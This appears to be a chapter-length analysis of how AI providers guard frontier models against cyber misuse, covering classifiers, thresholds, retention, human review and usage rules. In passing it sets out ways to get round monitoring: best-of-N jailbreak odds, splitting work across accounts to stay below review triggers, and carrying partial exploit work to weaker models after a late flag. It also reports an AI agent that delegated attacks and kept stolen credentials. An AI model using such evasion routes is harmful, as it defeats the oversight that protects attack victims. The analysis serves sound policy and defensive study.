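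Anthropic initially didn't notify users when one of Fable's safeguards took effect. The safeguard was meant to stop other developers from using Fable to build frontier AI systems, for example by designing the software that trains a large model on thousands of chips. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people who are willing to break it. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limits with the same visible fallback it used for cybersecurity.

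If a provider doesn't tell users when a safeguard has limited an answer, attackers can't tell which wording to change. But a researcher who triggers the safeguard by accident may take a poor answer for the best the model can do and build on it. Because that researcher doesn't know to complain, the provider also loses one of its main ways of finding false blocks.

### Flags that come late

A classifier can recognize a harmful task only after seeing enough of it. Anthropic measured how long this took on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an exploit. The test awards up to 16 points for progress, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any program the attacker chooses.

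Mythos 5, without safeguards, averaged 10.44 points and achieved full control on more than half of the flaws. It attempted each flaw five times under each of two conditions, for a total of 410 episodes. In one condition, it was prompted to continue if it stopped early. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of the episodes, on average after 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. A turn is one step in the model's work, such as running a command and reading the result.

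By the 27th turn, a model may have read the patch, located the flaw and made the program crash. Many of these steps are identical to ordinary debugging, which helps explain the delay. By contrast, the public safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt in the CyScenarioBench test of Opus 5.5.

Blocking the conversation at turn 27 prevents the remaining work, but the user keeps any notes and code that the model produced in the first 26 turns, and can give them to Opus 4.8 or to a downloadable model. Anthropic reported when the flags came, but not how many points the model had earned by then, so the value of the earlier work is unknown.

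How much a late flag matters depends on the task. The flaws in ExploitBench are already public and patched, and the exploit is the valuable part. Opus 4.8 averages 5.56 points, against 10.75 for Mythos 5 under the same conditions, so it would probably struggle to finish an exploit even with a good start. For someone searching for unknown flaws, the location may be most of what they need, so a flag that arrives after the model has pointed to the faulty line is too late.

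Anthropic's tests show that its classifiers consistently detect long attacks. The tests don't establish its other conclusion, that Fable gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8, because the attacker gets Fable's work until a classifier flags the attack and Opus's work after that. OpenAI reduces this problem within a single answer by pausing the answer during a check, but it can't take back earlier answers that looked harmless when the model wrote them.

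### The safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, a score above which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Better training can reduce both missed misuse and mistaken blocks, but changing a trained classifier's threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, which is why the classifiers block much of the low-risk work in the table above.

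A simple calculation shows why a provider might do this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm from allowing a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

*p > C / (C + H)*

If the harm from allowing a harmful request (*H*) is 1,000 times the harm from blocking a harmless one (*C*), the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. Fallback lowers *C*, which strengthens the case for a lower threshold. *H* includes only the harm that the model adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they already have, so it falls as other models catch up.

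In practice, nobody knows these numbers well. User complaints give the provider some idea of how many false blocks there are, but misses usually go unnoticed. The harm from a successful cyberattack can range from a nuisance to a national emergency. Two careful companies could therefore choose very different thresholds.

Anthropic also justifies the margin as a way to absorb minor jailbreaks. A trick that gets a request just past the classifier will often unlock only something in the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be of this kind. The margin offers weaker protection against an attacker who can make a seriously harmful request look completely innocent, because it separates requests by how dangerous they look to the classifier.

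### Why most blocks stop harmless conversations

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false blocks when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse. Stage one catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. Stage two catches 90% of the misuse it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it receives. The two stages make their errors independently.

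Stage one flags 95 of the 100 misuse conversations. It also flags 5% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is 499,995, so stage two receives 500,090 conversations. Stage two blocks 90% of the 95 misuse conversations, or about 86, and 1% of the 499,995 harmless ones, or about 5,000.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged at stage one | 95 | 499,995 | 500,090 |
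| Blocked at stage two | about 86 | about 5,000 | about 5,085 |

The system stops most of the misuse and wrongly blocks only one harmless conversation in 2,000, the same rate *Constitutional Classifiers++* achieved on ordinary traffic. Yet only about one blocked conversation in 59 is misuse, because there are almost 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. For half of the blocked conversations to be misuse, the system could wrongly block only about one harmless conversation in 117,000.

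Without the second stage, the provider would have to block everything flagged at the first. That would stop 95 misuse conversations instead of 86, but it would also block half a million harmless ones. The two-stage system also runs its expensive classifier on only 5% of traffic.

In the same example, suppose the provider widens the safety margin by lowering the threshold at stage two. That stage now catches 95% of the misuse it receives but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations. It stops about five more misuse conversations a day and blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or roughly a thousand for each extra misuse conversation stopped. The change may be worthwhile if one of the five would have led to an attack on a hospital, but may not be if all five users could have got the same help from another model.

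It is optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, because a harmless discussion of exploit code is likely to look suspicious at both. The conversations that reach stage two are therefore harder to judge than average. In the worst case, stage one would send stage two every harmless conversation that stage two tends to misjudge. The system would then block about 100,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 5,000, while the misuse it stopped would rise from 86 to at most 90. This means a provider can't estimate its false blocks by testing each stage separately and multiplying the error rates.

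In the example, a provider that closed each user's account after their first block would punish about 58 harmless users for every one who misused the model. Because a single block is such weak evidence of misuse, answering with a less capable model is a more sensible response.

A false block is more likely in a longer session. If a safeguard wrongly flags one exchange in 2,000, and the errors are independent, a coding session of 300 exchanges has about a 14% chance of at least one false flag. In Claude's apps, where the conversation stays with Opus after a switch, one error can affect the rest of the session unless the user notices and switches back.

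### Complaints and replies

At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes this figure but also reports that examples of blocked requests were already spreading online and that the cybersecurity and biology filters appeared "quite sensitive". It says Anthropic was entitled to impose the filters and was consistent in doing so, even if they frustrated users.

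The 5% figure includes all fallbacks, justified or not, so it isn't an error rate. It is still high compared with the 0.05% refusal rate of the 2026 research system, even allowing for the difference between a session and a single exchange. If misuse is nearly as rare as in the example above, almost all the people affected meant no harm.

Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement (copied on the writer Gwern Branwen's website) that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", and it promised to block less harmless work later. It had put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner. At the end of June it defended the wide margin as necessary to make Fable's other abilities widely available. This does little to help security engineers, because they get Opus 4.8 instead of Fable for much of the working day.

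Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks, although in July a retrained classifier flagged more everyday coding. In August the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, written for the software vendor Waxell, Kelly cites Anthropic's figure that the September model, Fable 5.1, had about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kelly argues that companies running coding agents must now do some of this checking themselves. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

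Outsiders can measure some of these errors. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for comparison, and counted the refusals. Such a test can show which subjects have the most false positives, but its results can quickly go out of date because, as seconds0 points out, the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and the company can retune it at any time without changing the model. Exam questions are also very different from the long coding sessions in which many cyber blocks occur.

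Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier is not intended to stop that use. Fable's classifiers are intended to stop penetration testing, so when they block an honest tester with a signed contract, Anthropic counts the block as correct. That tester would still be unable to use Fable for the job even if the false-positive rate fell to zero.

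## Human review, stored records and enforcement

An honest penetration tester whose request looks like an attack could show that it is legitimate with the client's contract, but only if the provider has someone read the case and ask. Reviewers can approve each output before the user gets it, or they can read stored records afterwards and act against accounts that misused the model. AI providers have almost always chosen to review afterwards.

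### Approval before release

Secure research environments routinely require approval before results are released. These are guarded computer systems where approved researchers can analyze confidential records, such as hospital files or tax returns, but can't copy anything out. When researchers want to publish a table or graph, they submit it to trained output checkers, who look for anything that could reveal facts about an identifiable person or company.

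The checkers follow written rules. A common one sets a minimum, often ten, for the number of people behind each figure. If a table shows that two people in a village have a rare disease, their neighbors may guess who they are. Another rule covers totals that come mostly from one contributor, since a region's steel sales reveal a company's sales if that company makes nearly all the steel. Many environments treat these as rules of thumb, so a checker can make an exception if the researcher explains why a small number is harmless, and can refuse a table that meets the minimum.

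Much of this work is mechanical, and the UK's SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) built software to do that part. Researchers run their usual analysis commands through the software, which applies the rules to each result and flags problems. They can then remove the flagged figures or request an exception and give a reason. A human checker sees the result, the software's assessment and the researcher's reason, and decides whether to release the result.

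A trained model is much harder to check before export than a table. A table has perhaps a few dozen numbers, and the checker knows what each one means. A model may have millions of weights, and a checker can't tell by reading them whether some encode a patient's record. Some simple types of model even contain their training records. The checker therefore has to attack the model, for example by testing whether its answers reveal who was in the training data. A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. The environment can avoid the problem by keeping the model inside and letting outsiders send it questions, which is a form of restricted access.

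Like a trained model, the output of a hacking-capable model is harder to check than a table. Reviewers can't tell by counting anything in a piece of exploit code whether it is safe to release, because the harm depends on who runs it and where.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI holds outputs for human approval under the published rules of its security programs. When OpenAI pauses during an answer, it does so to run automated checks. Anthropic comes closest to human approval by requiring firms that serve clients to have their own staff review the finished work.

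Speed is one reason. A researcher can wait a day for a table to be reviewed, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the last. If a reviewer spent six minutes approving each step of a 300-step task, review would take 30 hours.

In its 2022 preview of the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI limited the number of users and asked them not to share realistic images of faces, but users received their images immediately and OpenAI relied mainly on later review. In May 2022 the company reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

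### Misuse spread over many requests

Output checkers also have to consider results together, which they can't do without a record of earlier ones. Suppose a researcher publishes a table showing that 40 people in a district have a certain diagnosis, and later another showing that 39 of them are under 90. Both numbers are well above ten, but subtracting one from the other reveals that one person with the diagnosis is 90 or over.

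AI providers have the same difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a student, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

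Some jailbreaks can also be detected only across many prompts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance and the chances are independent, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. A safeguard that checks the variations together can detect the attack before it succeeds, even though each one alone gives little evidence of it.

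Comparing requests over time can also help detect stolen accounts. A thief who uses a bank's credentials may send requests that each look like the bank's own but together differ from the account's usual pattern.

On June 9, Anthropic began keeping the prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for consumer accounts, because the company already stored their conversations. The new rule affected organizations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards prompts and outputs after responding. An organization that wants a Mythos-class model can turn storage on for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

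By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Zero retention has always had exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

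The Cyber Verification Program also requires data storage. On Google's cloud, stored data from Mythos-class models normally stays in Google's environment, but program members there must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Vetted users give up some privacy in return for fewer blocks. This is reasonable on safety grounds, because once a model will write exploits for a user, the provider has few other ways to catch that user misusing them.

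The argument for storing records is stronger than the argument for storing them for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic says it must store data for a "meaningful period" but doesn't claim that this works out to 30 days. An attacker could spread the work over two months, and by the end of the second month Anthropic would have deleted the records from the first unless something in them had been flagged.

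### The confidentiality objection

Many organizations can't easily let an AI company store their work. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports. Rules often restrict who may see such material. A firm may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts if it lets another company hold its data.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these customers mostly accepted that monitoring was useful and wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do any human review. Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

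OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works. The customer's prompts and outputs stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If automated systems find a pattern across related interactions, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI can act on that signal, and the customer can defend itself by sending OpenAI more information.

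According to OpenAI's guidance for Daybreak, customers must now set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

On September 1, less than three months after introducing its rule, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored records into the customer's cloud account. It also gave eligible customers an exemption until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to the Fable models and to a customer's own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. The real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

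The new system entered public beta on November 23. Customers must still keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, but in their own storage and under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. When it finds something, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but Anthropic can't open the related data.

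The alert is a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

The table compares these arrangements with the companies' other rules for business customers. Its information on Private Retention and Safety Retention comes from OpenAI's data guide for developers. OpenAI can impose these forms of retention on particular customers who would otherwise have zero retention.

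| Arrangement | Storage of prompts and outputs | Access for the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: standard rule for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, at least 30 days | A small set of approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic: temporary exemption | None, apart from flagged content and legal requirements | No routine storage to review |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, 30 days | None |
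| OpenAI: standard rule for developers | With OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | Permitted for enforcing its policies |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | None, unless the customer shares content |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | None, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for content that classifiers flag | Human review of flagged content |

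### How well customer-held records work

The new systems remove most of a bank or law firm's original objection, because its records stay with a cloud company it already uses and only its own staff review flagged conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud provider's staff can read the content, and that Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers.

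Even under these arrangements, the model has to process each prompt to answer it, and the monitoring system has to process the stored copy. The arrangements are therefore less useful to a customer that objects to any outside system handling its data than to one that objects only to outside people reading it. OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model is processing them.

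A 30-day archive of sensitive conversations also creates risks that true zero retention avoids. A hacker could steal the archive from the customer's cloud account, or a court could order the customer to hand it over.

On Anthropic's own platform, the safeguards cover requests through the main programming interface but not uploaded files, batch jobs or sessions of its hosted agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Legal documents that a company uploads as files, for example, could be left unprotected. People with ordinary consumer accounts can't use either company's system.

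Customers must also trust that the software does only what the provider says. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argued that the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify. Technical limits on access are easier to audit than a written promise not to look, but each software update could change what data the system can access. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

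This privacy makes investigations weaker. Under its standard rule, Anthropic can read a flagged conversation and compare it with others. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it knows that something happened and depends on the customer to find out what. A bank with a large security team may investigate better than Anthropic would, since it knows which employee was running a test that day, but a small company may leave the alert unread. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer without removing it.

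The arrangement works much better when the customer is the victim than when it is the attacker. A customer whose credentials have been stolen, or whose agent has exceeded its instructions, has good reason to investigate. If the customer is the attacker, it receives the full alert about its own misuse, and the provider has to decide from a category and a severity score whether to cut off a paying customer that says nothing is wrong.

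Attackers may also divide their work among several organizations' accounts. A scan of one customer's storage can't connect its contents with conversations in another customer's storage. The provider can compare alerts from the different accounts, but only if the work in each account looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

OpenAI can get around this problem by telling a customer in writing that the customer can no longer use certain models with zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under the resulting Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff can read whatever the classifiers flag. But OpenAI must give this notice in advance, so a customer who is misusing the models has time to stop or move elsewhere.

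### From an alert to a ban

Enforcement starts with an alert from a classifier or another source. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Users can also report violations.

An investigator then reads the activity to work out what the person was doing and how. Stored records matter most at this stage, because one flagged request can lead back to weeks of earlier ones. Where the evidence allows, investigators also try to identify who is behind the account, which is easier when users have been vetted.

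The response depends on what reviewers find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists warnings, suspensions and permanent removal as possible responses. In the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic can also narrow a member's access. For example, it could return a red team to Defense Access while it asks for proof that a client had authorized a test. This disrupts an honest firm far less than a ban would, and it immediately stops the work that caused the concern.

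Anthropic also uses what it learns from banned accounts to improve detection. It studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they organized the model's work, and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic expanded its probes to cover signs of this behavior.

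Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which targeted about 50 organizations, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This case supports the argument for stored records, because a single task passed between agents may not look unusual on its own. CyberScoop highlighted other operations from the report, including a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits.

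Nearly all the reported misuse involved Anthropic's less capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the only case with a Fable or Mythos-class model concerned distillation, which means copying a model through its outputs. This is only mildly encouraging for the restricted models' safeguards, because Fable was public for less than three months of the period and offline for part of that time, and the report includes only operations that Anthropic found.

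These investigations account for a tiny part of enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The total covers every product and every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it is a poor measure of dangerous misuse of the best models. One person may also have opened many of the accounts.

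The total comes to about 63,000 bans a day. If a person had spent six minutes on each, Anthropic would have needed almost 800 people doing nothing else, so software must have made most of these decisions.

Appeals are the main protection against mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This could mean that the bans were accurate, or that the appeal reviewers rarely overruled the software. Most banned users never appealed, and many of them may have been spammers who opened another account instead. A company whose products run on Claude has more reason to appeal, because it loses money every day it is without access.

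Appeals are harder when the customer holds the records, because the provider can't check whether its software made a mistake unless the customer sends the conversation. A law firm may be unable to do that without breaching its duty of confidentiality to a client. It would then have to choose between that duty and its access to the model.

### How many reviewers it takes

In the earlier example, a provider with 10 million conversations a day blocked about 5,085 of them, of which about 86 were misuse. If human reviewers spent six minutes reading each blocked conversation, they would need about 509 hours a day, which would take about 64 people working eight hours each without a break.

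In practice it takes more reviewers, about 89, because conversations arrive seven days a week and each person works 40 hours a week. Six minutes per conversation is enough to dismiss a student's homework question but not to understand a coding session with 300 steps. Each reviewer would also see about 80 conversations a day and find only one or two cases of misuse, which makes it easy to stop paying attention.

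A provider can save work by reading a random sample of the flags. Reading a tenth of them takes about six reviewers, but finds only about nine of the 86 cases of misuse. Sampling is much better for measuring how well the classifiers work than for catching misuse. After a month, the reviewers would have found around 258 cases, give or take about 16, which is enough to estimate what share of the blocks are justified.

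Automated triage uses another model to rank the flags so that people read the worst first. If the top tenth of the ranking contained 80% of the misuse, the same six reviewers would find about 69 cases instead of nine. The provider can also review a 2% random sample of the remaining flags to check for misuse that was ranked too low for review.

| Method | Flags read per day | Hours | Reviewers at eight hours a day | Misuse found, out of 86 |
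|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 5,085 | 509 | 64 | 86 |
| Random tenth | 509 | 51 | 6 | 9 |
| Top tenth after triage | 509 | 51 | 6 | 69 |
| Top tenth, plus 2% of the rest | 600 | 60 | 8 | 69 |

The last method finds hardly any more misuse on a given day. Over a month, though, the extra sample should turn up about ten cases that the ranking had put near the bottom, and the provider can use them to improve the ranking. These cases matter because they may come from the most careful attackers. Someone who knows how to make a request look innocent to the classifier has a good chance of doing the same with the triage model, particularly if the provider trained both on similar data.

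Another way to save time is to group flags by account. If errors are random, a harmless user who is blocked once is unlikely to be blocked again soon, so a provider could have people review only accounts with several flags. But errors aren't random for a security engineer, whose ordinary work looks suspicious every day. Reviewers would spend much of their time on such people, while an attacker with 50 accounts could keep each one below the number of flags that triggers a review.

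None of these methods catches the 14 cases of misuse a day that the classifiers in the example never flagged. If the provider stores conversations, it may still find some of them later. When investigators learn how one attacker worked, they can search the past 30 days of records for others who used the same method. Without these records, the provider can only watch for the method in future.

Outsiders can't tell how close real review comes to any of these numbers. Anthropic describes its reviewers as a small, approved group but doesn't say in its retention rules how many there are, what training they have or how long they spend on a case. OpenAI's data guide also omits these details about the people who would read content under Safety Retention. Neither company says what share of flags a person reads or how often the reviewers disagree with the software.

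## Bans on harmful uses and on passing outputs on

Classifiers, reviewers and stored records cover only what happens while someone is using the model. To control what users do with an output afterwards, a provider has to write rules and get users to agree to them.

### Layers of rules

An approved security tester has to follow several sets of rules, the broadest of which is the provider's general usage policy for all customers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares the policies of major AI companies and finds many of the same bans, including bans on illegal activity, promoting violence, invading privacy and impersonating real people. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are still subject to its full usage policy, and membership doesn't loosen the safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

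Program terms add rules about who may use the access and for whose benefit. OpenAI also limits the targets by allowing members to use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Members must also accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits dual-use work that is malicious, lacks permission or goes beyond the permission given. Suppose a client hires a tester to attack its payment server, and the tester finds a way from there into the payroll system. Entering the payroll system would break the policy unless the client's permission covers it, even if the tester types the same commands on both systems.

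The acts Anthropic bans in every tier include damage to the physical world and election interference, as well as the mass destruction, denial-of-service attacks and extortion mentioned earlier. These bans apply even to testers who have the owner's permission. They do little to limit most honest testers, because a red team can show that it could have erased a database without erasing it. A team with Specialized Access may test a power grid's controls but may not damage the grid. The ban on requests with a stated malicious intent is the easiest to evade, since an attacker can leave the intent out.

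### Internal use, services and products

Vetting would be pointless if an approved firm could sell its access to anyone, so Anthropic has separate rules for work that reaches outsiders. These rules depend mainly on who directs the model and what the outsiders receive.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What outsiders receive | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The member's own staff | No service or product | Included in every tier |
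| Managed service | The member's own staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Separate approval for each service |
| Constrained product | The member's software; customers can't direct the model | The product's results, without raw output | Separate approval for each product; Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Customers, for example by writing prompts | Potentially anything the model returns | Not yet available |

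Internal use also includes bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products, as long as the researcher works independently and not for a client.

OpenAI's rules for Daybreak are simpler and stricter. Members may not resell access, relay other people's requests through their account (known as proxying), build Daybreak into a product or use it in anything customer-facing. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The rules allow members to test another company's systems with permission, but also limit Daybreak to internal use. A testing firm whose own staff run the model against a client's server, with the client's permission, may therefore still break the internal-use rule.

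The five-person testing firm from the earlier example now has Red Team Access at Anthropic and wants to test a client's payment server. It applies for approval of a managed service, explaining how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

Once approved, the firm's testers can use a Mythos model to write an exploit and run it against the server. They can then give the client a report that describes the flaw, explains how to repair it and includes evidence that the attack worked.

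The rules bar the client from using the model mainly because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not the client. A client that could prompt the model would in effect have Red Team Access without passing any checks. Sharing raw output is a smaller risk, but the output of a long session may include failed attacks, techniques that work on other companies' servers and flaws the model misunderstood. Staff review lets the firm remove what the client doesn't need and correct mistakes.

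Anthropic's public guidance doesn't settle whether the firm's report to the client may include the exploit itself. The client's engineers might want it to check their repair. The firm could avoid the question by keeping the exploit and running it again after the repair, but that would require another visit. If the client wants to use the model directly for defensive work, it can apply for its own access.

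### Once the output has left

A provider seldom sees what a tester does with an exploit, because the exploit is a file that can run on computers that never contact the provider. The provider may learn of misuse if the tester asks the model for help with an error message from a server they had no permission to test, or if investigators trace an attack to the tester's account. But code often carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, and people can rewrite the code.

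Sometimes even seeing the output wouldn't reveal a harmful use. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one and is fraudulent only because of the sender's purpose.

California's AI Transparency Act tries to extend control past this point. According to Henderson and Lemley, it requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labeling in place. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the license within 96 hours. Labels can help show where content came from but not what someone did with it, and many researchers doubt that they work reliably.

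### Whether courts would enforce the rules

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that providers could enforce many of their terms in court. Software companies usually rely on copyright to enforce theirs. A license allows people to copy a program on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions may be infringing the copyright. This probably doesn't work for AI outputs, because guidance from the US Copyright Office suggests that a model's developer isn't the author of its outputs, and most developers disclaim ownership of outputs or assign any rights to the user.

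The provider can still sue for breach of contract. American courts generally enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. However, federal copyright law overrides (preempts) state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. In 2022 a different appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim sought the same control over copying that copyright law provides. Henderson and Lemley think a provider that tried to control the copying of AI outputs could lose for the same reason.

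Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If our firm's client posts the exploit online, someone who downloads it has made no promise to Anthropic.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite obvious violations. For example, people had used openly available image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. Providers had suspended accounts but hadn't sought damages or court orders. Henderson and Lemley concluded that legislatures should ban harmful uses by statute and that developers should rely more on technical measures.

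Henderson and Lemley's argument is much stronger against limits on copying, such as bans on training rival models, than against bans on hacking. A promise not to attack a stranger's server has little in common with an author's right to control copies, so copyright law is less likely to preempt it. The two accept that courts might enforce some narrow rules on responsible use. A ban on giving raw output to clients is harder to classify because its purpose is security, but it restricts distribution, which copyright law also covers.

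Security programs also have clearer agreements than an ordinary website, which could matter in court. An applicant identifies its business, accepts the program's terms and, for client work, names an officer who signs off. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge rejected X's claims against a business that had collected public posts from its site. The judge distinguished the terms X sets for all its users from a contract negotiated at arm's length between two sophisticated parties. Program terms fall between the two, since members are professionals who knowingly agree to them, but a five-person firm probably can't negotiate them.

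A provider seldom needs a court to enforce these bans, because it can withdraw access. Henderson and Lemley agree that this works when people need an account to use the model. Withdrawing access can't recover an exploit that the user already has, but a lawsuit wouldn't do much better. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, while most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on the victim. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter someone who is willing to risk prison for hacking.

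The rules are therefore most effective against customers who depend on the provider more than it depends on them. In Anthropic's largest dispute over a use ban, Anthropic was the more dependent party.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used special Claude Gov models under a more permissive usage policy than other customers had. The policy allowed the department to use the models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

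Both bans were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring gave prompts a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said Anthropic wasn't trying to make military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

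The department argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael also warned that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a conflict, although the government later stopped relying on that claim. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

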